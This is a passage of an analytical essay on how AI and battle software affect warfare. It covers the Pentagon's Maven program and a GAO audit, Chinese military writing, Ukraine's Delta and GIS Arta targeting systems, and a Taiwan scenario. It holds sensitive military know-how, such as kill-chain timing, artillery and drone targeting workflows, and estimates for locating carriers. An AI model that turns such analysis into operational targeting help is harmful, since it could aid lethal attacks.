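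The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Pentagon had no framework for deciding which investments served the goal or for measuring progress. Officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had a separate programme, and many of the commands were building their own data systems. The original slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see that idea as unrealistic.

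Many of the obstacles concerned permission to use data. Once somebody has marked a file as closed to foreigners, for example, the label can be difficult to remove, even when sharing the file would serve American interests. The United States may have agreements to share data with both Australia and Japan, but if those two have no agreement with each other, it cannot put them on the same network. Officials the auditors interviewed knew of nobody working on the classification problem, and the team leading the effort said the problem was outside its authority. More AI analysts could help find files with outdated labels, but a person with the right authority would still have to change the labels.

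The audit also records gains. Central Command said that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day after adopting data-sharing methods from one series of experiments. In another case, linking two systems let planners see immediately whether they could supply a proposed operation. The 18th Airborne Corps, which runs the Scarlet Dragon exercises, had processed 55 targets a day in support of a real operation, and its officials believed that advanced AI could eventually raise this to 5,000. This is another reason to treat the 5,000 a day often credited to Maven as a hoped-for capacity.

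Successful methods did not spread easily. Officials from the corps told GAO that other units found it hard to copy their approach without written guidelines. GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework, share lessons across the department, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon partly agreed with the first recommendation and agreed with the other two. In July 2026 GAO still listed all three as open, meaning it had not confirmed that the Pentagon had carried them out.

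Since the audit, the Pentagon has moved oversight of Maven to its central AI office, and officials were told in a March 2026 memo to consider putting Maven under a single programme office. According to CSIS, the 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for the Pacific. These steps could reduce duplication, but they do not settle who may share what with whom.

### Maven's nine years

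Maven itself needed nine years to go from an experiment to a planned permanent programme.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2017 | The Pentagon starts Project Maven |
| 2022 | The Pentagon divides responsibility between its mapping agency and its new AI office |
| May 2024 | Palantir wins a contract worth up to $480 million |
| May 2025 | The Pentagon raises the limit to $1.3 billion |
| 9 March 2026 | The deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, orders permanent status by 30 September |

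The 2022 division ran into trouble in Congress (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). Feinberg's order makes Maven a programme of record, a formal programme with its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, says the change should give Maven stable funding and help all the services adopt it. The army will handle future contracts with Palantir.

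Forces were already using Maven during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, so they did not wait nine years to use it. Its spread has also sped up. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, put the figure above 100,000 in September 2026. The number of users therefore doubled roughly every seven months, which suggests that the nine-year path reflects budgets and oversight more than how fast soldiers will take up a useful program.

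Replacing one part of Maven proved hard, however. Customers of Palantir's commercial product can choose a language model from a catalogue, but Anthropic's Claude was the only one available to Maven on the Pentagon's classified networks when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on other models, because connecting anything to classified systems takes so much work.

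OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. Palantir says its software works with any model. That is compatible with Michael's complaint if most of the delay comes from getting a model onto the network. A security approval can take 18 months, three times as long as Trump's deadline. More chips would not have shortened the approval, and staff would still have had to learn where the new model makes mistakes.

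### What Chinese officers write about their own forces

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), discusses similar obstacles in its own journals. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles and news pieces from 16 journals and official media, dated January 2024 to July 2025, for the RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. The Chinese writers want AI to speed up the whole kill chain, but they complain of too little real-world data, especially on underwater operations and complex air combat. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has few records of how its modern equipment performs against an enemy. Some writers propose using synthetic data instead, which helps only if the people who generate it already know roughly how a battle would go.

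They also worry about the officers who will use the systems. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. Proposed remedies include standard AI courses and temporary postings to large civilian construction projects that use AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 earlier Chinese journal articles, published from 2020 to 2022, about the difficulties of developing and using military AI.

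Wang and colleagues found reports of Chinese units using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussion of using it for faster decisions and cooperation between unmanned systems. This is limited evidence of a Chinese lag, because the PLA has good reason to keep successful combat systems secret, the researchers could read only abstracts of some articles, and journal articles may not reflect what units do.

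According to *The Machine Staff*, Chinese procurement documents describe AI decision aids partly as a way to compensate for weak officers. In the call-centre study described earlier, AI tools helped novices much more than the average worker. Similarly, an officer who struggles to assess a battlefield might gain a great deal from a competent second opinion. But an inexperienced officer is less likely to notice when the software has mistaken decoys for real vehicles. War on the Rocks therefore expects PLA headquarters to be an inviting target for deception. The aids would probably help most with operations the PLA has planned and rehearsed for years, and least once an enemy has changed its methods.

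### Why headquarters still needs local initiative

A government that wants tight control of its army might use a million AI planners at one headquarters to direct every platoon. However, *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) finds that some PLA researchers favour mission command, in which senior commanders set the aim and local units decide how to achieve it. That conflicts with the Communist Party's preference for central control, so the paper predicts that the PLA will adopt it unevenly. In some units, senior commanders might bypass the officers between them and the front, while in others, junior officers might exceed their authority during a crisis.

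Burdette's RAND report on AI and future warfare finds that mission command will remain desirable even when AI makes planning abundant. According to ScienceBlog, this is because front-line units and headquarters each know things the other does not. AI makes both more capable without removing this difference in knowledge.

An example shows how delay can make orders wrong. Suppose an AI planner at headquarters chooses the right action 90% of the time when its information is current, while a lieutenant at the front does so 75% of the time. Each minute, there is a 10% chance that the situation changes in a way only the lieutenant can see, such as a road being blocked. An order based on the old situation will then be wrong.

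| Delay between observation and order | Headquarters is right | Lieutenant is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 75% |
| 1 minute | 81% | 75% |
| 5 minutes | 53% | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 31% | 75% |

With a ten-minute delay, even a perfect planner at headquarters would be right only 35% of the time. A faster data link would help far more than a better model, though the enemy could jam it. Headquarters would still do better on questions whose answers change slowly or that need information from many units, such as where to send scarce missiles.

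AI could also work beside the lieutenant, and may not need a data centre to do so. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, an essay in War on the Rocks, describes dozens of AI agents running in its author's basement on six graphics cards and a stack of small Apple computers, and calls for units to have models that they control themselves. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the American military to assume that most future operations will take place where connections are poor or absent, which strengthens the case for local models.

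### Armies at war change faster

Armies have also sometimes changed their doctrine quickly. After the Normandy landings in June 1944, thick hedgerows stopped American tanks and exposed the infantry. Soldiers welded steel teeth to the tanks so that they could cut through, and infantry, tank crews and engineers worked out new ways to attack together. Much of this happened within about seven weeks, before the breakout in late July, according to Michael Doubler's *Busting the Bocage* (1988). In Biddle's own example from 1918, the German army issued new instructions for the attack in January and retrained dozens of divisions before the offensive in March, although it was building on more than three years of hard-won experience.

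Modern software can change faster still. During one recent deployment, the 18th Airborne Corps produced 62 software updates in ten months, about one every five days. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website that gives staff access to commercial AI models, reached 1.5 million users in six months.

In combat, people have a strong reason to drop old habits, and they learn quickly which new ones work. Ryan, a retired Australian general, says in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that Western militaries at peace have often failed to adapt as fast as Ukraine and Russia. The Pentagon hopes to narrow the gap with a new command for drones and other autonomous systems, which would have its own staff, budget and career paths. It wants Congress to help establish the command by October 2027. That is quick for a large institution, but a war could start and end in less time.

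The quickest wartime changes tend to be ones that a few units can make with equipment they already have. Creating a new branch, training thousands of specialists or persuading another service to share its data takes longer. A force can use a new program within weeks if it has already done this work. Otherwise, it may spend the first months of a war doing it.

AI labour might also speed up some of the slow work. A model could read the records of every Scarlet Dragon exercise and draft the guidelines that other units lacked. It could also play the enemy in simulations, letting a staff that now rehearses a large battle twice a year do so twice a week. According to Wang and colleagues, Chinese publications already describe many uses of AI in education and simulated training. Simulated practice would help headquarters staff most, because gun crews and pilots still need to practise with real equipment,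 which takes fuel, ammunition and space.

### What the tests have measured

The most striking published test covered only planning. At Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI system took less than a minute to produce plans that evaluators rated 97% viable, while human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48%. "Viable" meant a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the available forces, not that it would defeat an enemy. The vendor had cleaned and organised the data beforehand, and the trial lasted two weeks. *The Machine Staff*, which reports the results, adds that experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions that made some plans unworkable.

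User counts are even less informative about fighting. A staff officer who opens Maven once a week to check a map counts the same as one who runs every strike through it. Nobody has published a comparison of similar units that separates the effect of the software from the effect of retraining and reorganising around it.

An exercise could do this with four groups of similar units. Two groups would keep their old methods, and two would first retrain and reorganise. One group in each pair would have the software. The numbers below are invented and show how many targets each group might destroy with the same sensors and ammunition.

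| | Old methods | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 10 | 14 |
| With the software | 12 | 30 |

Here the software adds two targets for units that keep their old methods and 16 for units that adopt new ones. A result like this would support Biddle's view that skill and technology multiply each other. If the software added about as much with either set of methods, a force could get most of the benefit without reorganising, and slow changes in doctrine would be a much smaller obstacle.

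## Ukraine: where software changed the result and where it did not

The war in Ukraine is a rougher test than such an exercise would be. Both armies have used battle software since 2022, and their most pressing shortages have changed several times.

| Episode | Scarcest inputs | What software added | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery fighting, 2022 | Guns, and time to direct them | Fire missions in about a minute | Software in some single battles; rockets and Russian troop shortages in the larger ones |
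| Ukrainian offensive, 2023 | Mine-clearing vehicles, trained troops, shells | A shared map and faster fire | Minefields and a defender who knew the plan |
| Avdiivka, winter 2023–24 | Shells | Targets that guns could not fire on | Shells, troops and bombs |
| Exercise in Estonia, 2025 | Practice against drones | Targets shared between units at once | Software and experienced crews together |
| The front in 2026 | Probably infantry and skilled pilots | Fast sharing and a first look at video | New mid-range drones, with software behind them |

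### Fire missions in under a minute

Russia had far more guns than Ukraine, and 20 times as many on some parts of the front as late as May 2023, according to New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023). Each Ukrainian gun therefore had to hit more targets and survive longer. GIS Arta and Kropyva, two programs that run on tablets and laptops, helped with both.

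GIS Arta works rather like a taxi app. It grew out of a ballistic calculator that Yaroslav Sherstyuk, an artillery officer and self-taught programmer, wrote in his spare time in 2013.

1. A drone crew, an observer with a phone, a radar or a satellite supplies the position of a target.
2. Gun crews mark themselves as available.
3. The program compares the target with each crew's position, range and ammunition. It might send a mortar team against soldiers in the open and a howitzer against a vehicle.
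4. An operator assigns the mission, and several guns in different places can fire at the same target.

New America puts the time from target to fire mission at as little as 30 to 45 seconds. The trade magazine article *Ukraine Conflict* reports that some response times fell from 20 minutes to under a minute. Kropyva is a map and fire-control program that first became popular with artillery units. *….and now something entirely different…*, a post on the military blog xxtomcooperxx, gives average times for Kropyva and how far each had fallen.

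| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a request for fire (GIS Arta, some cases) | 20 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Set up a howitzer battery (Kropyva) | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Fire at an unplanned target (Kropyva) | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Fire back at enemy guns (Kropyva) | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |

These figures are hard to check without mission logs, but savings of this size are plausible because the old method relied on radio calls and paper maps. After such savings, even faster software would add little. A shell takes 75 seconds to travel 25 kilometres, according to RUSI's *Russia’s Artillery War in Ukraine*. A strike that took 20 minutes to arrange would therefore land after about 21 minutes. One that took 45 seconds would land after two minutes, and instant software would reduce that by only another 45 seconds.

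The best-known success came in May 2022, when Russian forces tried to cross the Siverskyi Donets river and lost an estimated 73 tanks and armoured vehicles and about 1,500 soldiers. One of GIS Arta's developers told Asia Business Daily's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program* that the program had assigned targets there, but could not say that it was the only tool used. River crossings suit artillery unusually well because vehicles have to queue at a bridge whose position the defender knows, so a slower staff might also have hit many of them.

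Software is harder to credit for Ukraine's larger successes in 2022. *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2024), a study for the London think tank RUSI, explains why Russia's offensive in the eastern Donbas region stopped that July. Russia had lost many of its best troops and had organised its units badly for large attacks. It compensated with massed artillery until Ukrainian precision strikes destroyed the supply sites behind the guns. In September Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv, mainly because Russia had too few soldiers there. Software may have helped Ukraine choose which supply sites to strike, but Ukraine could not have hit them without long-range rockets.

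### Delta, from 50 users to 200,000

Delta is Ukraine's main battle management system, software that shows friendly and enemy forces on a shared map and assigns tasks to units. Volunteers from the group Aerorozvidka started it between 2014 and 2016 (accounts differ). For years the army mostly resisted it and kept its paper maps and radios, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Hé lộ vũ khí uy lực nhất của Ukraine*. Some of its doubts were reasonable. Early users entered many false, unverified reports, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war*, so commanders could not tell which Russian vehicles on the map were real. In January 2021 the military leadership disbanded the unit that was developing Delta.

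Delta had about 50 registered users when Russia invaded in February 2022. As Russian columns drove towards Kyiv, the army asked Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of Aerorozvidka, to look for weak points. He used Delta to turn many reports, some from civilians who had watched tanks pass their homes, into a live picture of the advance. Ukraine had thousands of willing observers that week but no quick way to combine what they saw. This is probably the clearest case in the war where organised information was the scarce input.

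More than 200,000 people now use Delta. The defence minister ordered its use at every level of Ukraine's forces on 6 August 2025, about a decade after the first version. That is roughly as long as Maven took to become a permanent programme, even though Ukraine was at war throughout.

CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* describes how Delta works. Drones, satellites, fixed cameras and scouts feed its map, and centres in eight cities near the front combine their reports. Data centres abroad store the data, out of reach of Russian missiles, and front-line users mostly connect through Starlink, the satellite internet service. Each month, soldiers enter more than 600,000 enemy objects, and drone crews use Delta to schedule some 106,000 flights so that they do not jam one another or search the same field twice.

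Vezha streams footage from hundreds of drones, and a linked program, Avengers, uses computer vision to find vehicles in it. In September 2024 Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, or about 52,000 a month. That is less than a tenth of the number of objects that soldiers entered. The two counts may overlap, and either may include the same tank many times, but people were evidently still finding most of the objects.

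Digi24's *Delta, cea mai puternică armă a Ucrainei*, citing The New York Times, describes a strike that shows how quickly Ukrainian forces can now go from spotting a target to attacking it. A reconnaissance drone filmed a Russian soldier running between trees. An officer in an underground command post typed in the coordinates, and a diamond appeared on the map of every unit nearby. Within minutes, three attack drones had taken off. The first missed, so the officer sent its video and the location to the other drone teams. The article also says that anything moving near the front can be hit within seconds, but this strike took minutes because the drones had to take off and fly there.

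Delta also saves weapons by keeping a history of each target. Clicking on a Russian howitzer shows when somebody first saw it, how often Ukrainian units have attacked it and which ones. If a fifth of all strikes had been going to targets that were already destroyed, ending that waste would raise the number of useful strikes by a quarter, with no extra drones.

### Ten Ukrainians at an exercise in Estonia

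In 2025 more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries trained in Estonia in an exercise called Hedgehog. Ten Ukrainian drone specialists joined Estonian units and brought Delta with them. In one day the drone force eliminated two battalions and left the larger units they belonged to unable to fight, according to a Wall Street Journal report retold by CEPA, a Washington think tank. A former Estonian drone specialist at the exercise called the outcome "horrible" for the British and Estonian troops on the other side.

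The ten Ukrainians worked inside Estonian units, and two battalions usually have between 1,000 and 2,000 soldiers, perhaps a tenth of the 16,000 people there. The losses were simulated, and CEPA does not give the rules umpires used to decide when a drone had destroyed a vehicle, or say how far the defenders could jam drones. If the umpires counted every drone that arrived as a kill, ten vehicles lost in Estonia might have been two to four in Ukraine, at the failure rates OSW reported for FPV strikes.

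Another exercise, held recently at an American training centre in Germany, gave a similar result. James Andreasen, an American helicopter instructor who spent six months with the command that supports Ukraine, describes it in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. A Ukrainian team the size of a platoon, usually a few dozen soldiers, stopped an American armoured brigade, which normally has thousands. American crews often saw parts of the battle, but what they saw did not reach the right people in time.

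Andreasen thinks the main lesson is about organisation. The Ukrainians had specialised reconnaissance, strike and jamming crews who talked directly to one another and already had permission to fire. US forces may pass a target through several separate programs, with a soldier retyping the coordinates between them. In his experience, even Maven has not given front-line crews the same easy access.

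Both exercises set Delta and combat veterans against troops who had neither, so they cannot show how much the software contributed. The defenders would probably also do better a second time, after learning to hide from drones.

### The 2023 offensive

In May 2023, New America expected software to be one of Ukraine's key capabilities in its coming offensive. The offensive began in June and failed to reach any of its objectives.

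According to Watling and colleagues, Ukraine planned for 12 brigades to break through 30 kilometres of front in the southern Zaporizhzhia region and isolate the town of Tokmak within seven days. At that speed, they would have faced only about 30% of the 105,000 Russian troops in the area. The first attacks failed, so Russia had time to use all of them.

Mines did much of the damage. The corps that led the attack had ten mine-clearing vehicles, which overheated after long use. Usually only the first vehicle in each column had mine-clearing equipment. When a Russian missile stopped it, the vehicles behind could not turn round or pass without leaving the cleared lane and hitting mines. Russian artillery then fired on the whole column. Russia also deepened its minefields from the standard 120 metres to 500, too deep for mine-clearing equipment to breach, according to Al Jazeera's *Ukraine’s long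 arm disrupts Crimea, its patience breaches Russian defences* (2023).

The Guardian's *Ukraine’s slow progress piles pressure on west to keep up supply* (2023) cites an estimate that Ukrainian forces advanced 700 to 1,200 metres every five days. The Russian defences were about 30 kilometres deep, so crossing them at that pace would have taken four to seven months.

Ukraine was also short of firepower. It never had more than 55 of its NATO-standard 155-mm guns working at once on the main line of attack, and each fired between 10 and 70 shells a day. Together they fired at most 3,850 shells a day and sometimes as few as 550. Ukraine had about seven guided rockets a day for the entire war zone.

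Jamming made some precision weapons much less effective. Excalibur, a satellite-guided shell, was effective about 70% of the time at the start of the war, but by August 2023 it hit the chosen point only 6% of the time. A target that had once taken one or two shells now took about 17. By then, Excalibur was less accurate than unguided shells.

More analysts would have told the planners little about the mines, because war games with Ukraine's partners had already identified minefields and Russian attack helicopters as serious problems. Ukraine still started the offensive with far fewer mine-clearing vehicles than doctrine requires. Its partners were sending more in August, but crews were not ready to use them until October, when the offensive was over. The United States also waited until October to allow strikes with ATACMS missiles on the helicopters' airfields.

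The planners' analysis of Russian morale was weaker. They hoped that a violent first attack would make Russian troops run, as they believed had happened near Kharkiv. A good AI adviser might well have pointed out that there had been too few Russians near Kharkiv. It is less clear that anyone would have acted on the advice, because the planners felt they had to attempt an offensive, and Ukraine's leaders feared that foreign support would fade without one.

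AI planners might have helped most with coordination. On the first night the assault began about three hours after the bombardment, so the troops attacked in daylight, and some Ukrainian units fired on each other. But better timetables could have given only limited help to soldiers with five weeks of basic training and perhaps a month of training together. Watling and colleagues estimate that preparing a force for such an attack takes about eight months.

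Russia also learned from leaked American documents, public statements and intercepted communications where the attack would come and roughly when. Its aircraft dropped dozens of glide bombs a day, and Ukraine could not have built an air force in time to stop them. Watling and colleagues wrote their study with Ukraine's General Staff and call it partial, so they may have been too gentle on Ukrainian commanders, but their account of the shortages does not depend on who was to blame.

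### Targets in view and no shells

By early 2024 Ukraine was severely short of shells because American aid had stalled in Congress and European factories could not make up the difference. Euronews (2024) reported that Ukraine was firing 2,000 shells a day, down from 7,000 the previous summer. *The Peril of Ukraine's Ammo Shortage* (Watling, 2024) compared Russia and Ukraine.

| February 2024 | Ukraine | Russia |
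|---|---|---|
| Shells fired per day | 2,000 | About 10,000 |
| Artillery pieces | About 350 | Over 4,000 |
| Shells per piece per day | 5.7 | 2.5 |

According to OSW (2024), Ukraine said it needed 200,000 155-mm shells a month, or about 6,700 a day. It was firing less than a third of that along a 750-mile front.

Artillery crews could often see targets they lacked the shells to shoot at. A gun commander named Vitalii said in the Kyiv Independent's *Our reserves will run out* that five Russian soldiers standing together were no longer always enough to justify an order to fire. In the same article, battery commander Roman Holodivskyi said he spotted an assault group at a perfect distance and asked to fire as many shells as possible, but his superior allowed only five. He needed three to find the range, which left two to do damage. He said he could have wiped the group out with ten. Another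 commander said in Al Arabiya's *A key withdrawal shows Ukraine without enough artillery to fight Russia* (2024) that he needed 100 to 120 shells per unit per day to repel an attack and had a tenth of that.

By Holodivskyi's numbers, if more accurate coordinates had spared him the three ranging shots, he could have fired all five shells at the target instead of two, doing two and a half times as much damage. With ten shells and no improvement in aim, he would have had seven left for the target, three and a half times as many. Software could therefore have stretched the supply, but these crews already had drones to watch where shells landed, so they had probably already made the easiest savings.

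Ukraine also used FPV drones in place of shells where it could. Jamming and bad weather stopped many of them, cold shortened their range, and they carried only small explosive charges. They worked best alongside artillery, which could destroy the Russian jammers first, so a lack of shells made the drones less useful too.

Avdiivka, a town in the east that Ukraine had fortified for years, fell in February 2024 after four months of intensified Russian attacks. Ukrainian soldiers there told Al Arabiya that Russia had changed its tactics to exploit Ukraine's shortage of shells and had begun sending small groups of infantry. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 18, 2024* (2024) describes Russian forces using Ukraine's "shell hunger" to press along the whole front.

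The shortage of shells was only one cause of the withdrawal. A Ukrainian spokesman told the Kyiv Independent that the Russians had forced his side out "with thousands of tons of meat and bombs", meaning mass infantry assaults and air strikes. More shells would have stopped many of the assaults, since a few rounds can kill infantry as they leave cover. They would have done little against the aircraft, which only air defence could keep away. The published evidence does not show which shortage mattered most, but more analysts would not have relieved any of them.

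### How long the software lead lasted

Russia had started earlier than Ukraine in some respects. It tested a digital command system for front-line units in a 2016 exercise and put it into production by 2018, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. In combat the system's data links were unreliable and easy to jam. Russian units instead used AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, and streamed drone video on Discord, a chat service for gamers.

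Neither app was safe. Russia banned Discord in 2024, although many units kept using it, and in early 2025 a version of AlpineQuest with hidden spyware spread among Russian troops.

| | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GIS Arta and Kropyva direct artillery | Civilian apps; the official system performs poorly |
| Early 2024 | Delta belongs to the defence ministry | Units receive trial versions of Glaz/Groza |
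| August 2025 | Delta becomes standard in all forces | Glaz/Groza is fairly widespread; Russia announces Svod, a system for shared battlefield awareness |

Russia's Glaz/Groza software does much the same job as GIS Arta. A drone operator marks a target with one click, one program works out its coordinates, and a second calculates how to aim the guns. CSIS says the software cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. Russia was testing it less than two years after the Siverskyi Donets river crossing and was using it widely after a little more than three. Russian military scholars estimated in early 2025 that their side was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software that manages drones.

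Even the early gap varied. According to RUSI, Russian forces could carry out an artillery strike in as little as three minutes when their own system worked, but took 30 when it did not. Ukraine's advantage seems to have been that more of its units routinely carried out fast strikes.

Russia was slow because its state institutes were used to building missiles and still gathered software requirements partly on paper questionnaires. Computing power had little to do with it. Volunteers and civilian engineers produced much of the software Russian troops now use. The army then spread the successful programs quickly by teaching them in its academies and drone schools.

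Russian developers adapt AI models that others have released, including Meta's Llama and the Chinese model Qwen, and run them on their own closed systems. Russia considers its image recognition ready or nearly ready for use, but its text-analysis software still experimental. AI planners would rely on text analysis, so Ukraine or NATO could still have a lead there, though nobody has yet shown how much it would help in this war.

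### Why the front stopped moving in 2026

Russia captured only 119 square kilometres between January and October 2026, about 2.4% of what it took in the same months of 2025, according to Adevărul's *Armata rusă a ocupat în 2026 doar 119 km pătrați în Ucraina* (2026), which cites the Institute for the Study of War. In September and October, Russia lost 108 square kilometres more than it gained.

Colonel Artem Martynenko, who oversees Delta's development, calls the program the nervous system of the drone force that almost stopped the Russian advance. He may be right, but Delta alone cannot explain the change, because Ukraine was already using it widely in 2025, when Russia took nearly 4,900 square kilometres in the same ten months. The institute's George Barros attributes the difference to drones that Ukraine lacked in 2025, which hit targets 30 to 200 kilometres behind the front. They have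 destroyed depots, command posts and air defences, and left Russian front-line units short of ammunition and fuel.

Software very likely made those drones more effective, since somebody has to find the depots and choose among them. But the comparison between the two years suggests that a new weapon made Ukraine's existing software more valuable.

Ukraine has also attacked with some success. In September it pushed Russian troops back near the town of Lyman, using tanks and other heavy armour that drones had kept off the battlefield for years. Before the assault, Ukrainian forces wrecked Russian supply lines and studied Russian positions. As it began, they struck the Russian drone operators. The Ukrainian commander there claims to have liberated 277 square kilometres by mid-October.

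Russia's autumn push in the Donbas has centred on the small town of Dobropillia and had not broken through by 2 December (Meduza, *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle*, 2026). Both armies were ready to send more reserves there while American-brokered talks continued. In the last week of November, Russia lost more ground than it gained for the sixth week in a row, though by the smallest margin of the six, and Ukraine gained none (Jomini of the West, *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, 2026).

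### What is scarce now

Avengers now continuously inspects the video connected to Delta. When it finds a probable vehicle, it shows an alert beside the feed, and a person checks the image, labels the object and puts it on the map. Ukraine's defence ministry says Avengers identifies 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video, in about 2.2 seconds each. That figure doesn't cover false alarms or vehicles that no camera can see. Soldiers also use general-purpose AI models to translate, summarise documents, write software and draft reports.

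By a rough calculation, checking Avengers' detections takes few people. At the 2024 rate of 12,000 detections a week, the system found about 71 objects an hour across the whole front. If each check takes a minute, one or two people on duty could keep up. Even if nine alerts in ten were false, making ten times as many to check, 12 people would be enough. The rate is probably much higher now, but it would have to rise enormously before checking became the bottleneck. A thousand more AI analysts could still help by piecing together patterns over weeks, such as the routes of supply trucks.

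Attack drones look less scarce than they were. In February 2024 five soldiers standing together might not have justified firing a single shell, while in 2026 three drones were sent after one running soldier. The 2026 example is only one strike, however, and brigades differ widely in what they receive.

Skilled pilots are harder to replace with software. Andreasen reports that experienced Ukrainian pilots often fly the final attack by hand, because they destroy more targets that way than with automatic guidance. A good pilot can pick out a target's weak spot and notice when the software has locked on to the wrong object. Guidance helps experienced pilots mainly when jamming cuts their link to the drone. Others report that guidance greatly improves hit rates. Both findings could be true, since the software may help beginners most.

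Infantry is probably Ukraine's scarcest input for attacks, though the evidence is indirect. In 2023 an average battalion could produce at most two platoons of fully capable assault troops, and it could no longer attack once it lost them. Near Lyman, Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps first used two armed ground robots in September 2026 and had 28 in action by early November, which suggests that it badly wants substitutes for soldiers. Drones can stop an advance, but somebody still has to occupy a trench after the defenders leave.

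Russia appears to have a similar problem. A Ukrainian military spokesman said on 4 December that Russia was losing soldiers, largely to drones, faster than it could replace them, according to UA.News' *Potencjał ofensywny sił zbrojnych Federacji Rosyjskiej na linii starcia stopniowo maleje* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, though Russia's small territorial gains this year are consistent with his claim.

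### Which lessons depend on a static front

Delta became more useful as the front stopped moving. CEPA describes early drone work as improvised video streams, which gave way to organised tracking once both armies had dug in. A record of where a howitzer has been is more useful if the howitzer stays in the same wood for a month. Fixed cameras, underground command posts and reliable internet also take time to set up, and an army advancing 20 kilometres a day would leave many of them behind.

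Drones have favoured the defender. Watling and colleagues point out that a defending unit moves less, so it can more easily keep its drones from interfering with one another. Its drones also fly close to their own antennas, while the attacker has to leave its hiding places and decoys. The defence of Kyiv in 2022 shows that shared maps can also work in a fast-moving war. But Ukraine was fighting on its own land, with civilians reporting what they saw, and an invading army could not count on such help.

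RAND's study examines which features of the war in Ukraine would recur in a war between the United States and Russia or China. Hvizda and colleagues trace many of the problems seen in Ukraine to neither side controlling the air. They expect NATO to gain control of the air against Russia, so the slow trench fighting might not recur. But FlightGlobal quotes a caveat that this would be air superiority only "in the traditional sense". Small drones would presumably keep flying beneath NATO's jets, and the software that directs the drones would still matter. The researchers think it possible that neither side would control the air in the Pacific.

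Hvizda and colleagues expect other lessons to hold more widely. Long wars need weapons that are cheap and quick to replace, and decisions made years earlier about factories can determine what munitions an army has. Almost any state in a long, intense war will need outside help. They also conclude that competence matters at least as much as technology, and admit that analysts measure it poorly in peacetime. They recommend giving junior commanders more practice in making decisions, because forces that must scatter to avoid drones cannot wait for orders.

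Other countries will soon test how well Delta works outside Ukraine. Several are on a waiting list, and the first should receive it in 2027 (Allison, 2026, *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*). Germany is set to be the first NATO country to use it and will adapt the system for its own forces (Mukhina, 2026, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*). It will not get Ukraine's combat data, so German crews will start with an empty map and have to learn through exercises what Ukrainian crews learned in combat.

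## What more AI workers would add in a war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would test how much more AI workers could add at sea and over long distances. China claims the self-governing island and has not ruled out taking it by force. An invasion fleet would cross a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. Many American aircraft and ships would operate from Okinawa or from Guam, which is some 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan. The United States has not publicly committed to fight. In March 2026 its intelligence agencies judged that China was unlikely to start a war in 2027, according to *Iran War Complicates Contingency Plans to Defend Taiwan, Some U.S. Officials Say*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

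### Finding ships

An invasion fleet is easier to find than a missile launcher in a valley. The ships would have to load for days in known ports, and at 15 knots the crossing takes about five hours. In the revisit model, a sensor that covers the area every two hours is certain to see a ship exposed for five. American analysts would still have to tell landing ships from escorts, fishing boats and decoys. But once China began jamming satellites and shooting down drones, working sensors would probably become scarcer than analysts.

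China's search for American aircraft carriers is harder, and faster analysis would help it more. Suppose Chinese staff need 45 minutes to analyse an image and approve a strike, and the missile takes another 15 to arrive. In that hour, a carrier moving at 30 knots could have gone anywhere within an area of about 9,700 square kilometres. If AI workers cut the 45 minutes to one minute, the area shrinks to about 690 square kilometres, and the missile's own radar has a much better chance of finding the ship. China has hundreds of intelligence satellites and thousands of missiles, so analysis may well be what limits its strikes on carriers.

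Analyzing satellite images takes few chips, however. If 510 satellites each sent down 1,000 images a day, and a copy of a model spent a minute on each image, about 350 copies could keep up. Even if 100 copies checked every image, the total would be about 35,000, a small fraction of the million or more copies that China could probably run.

Submarines pose a different problem because water hides them from satellites. China is building a network of research ships and underwater sensors to map the ocean, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. Its military has also asked suppliers for underwater vehicles and sensor networks that might track American submarines, Sam Bresnick reports in an essay for Perry World House. The supply of sensors limits this work more than the supply of analysts, because an analyst can't find a submarine that no sensor has detected.

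### Sinking an invasion fleet

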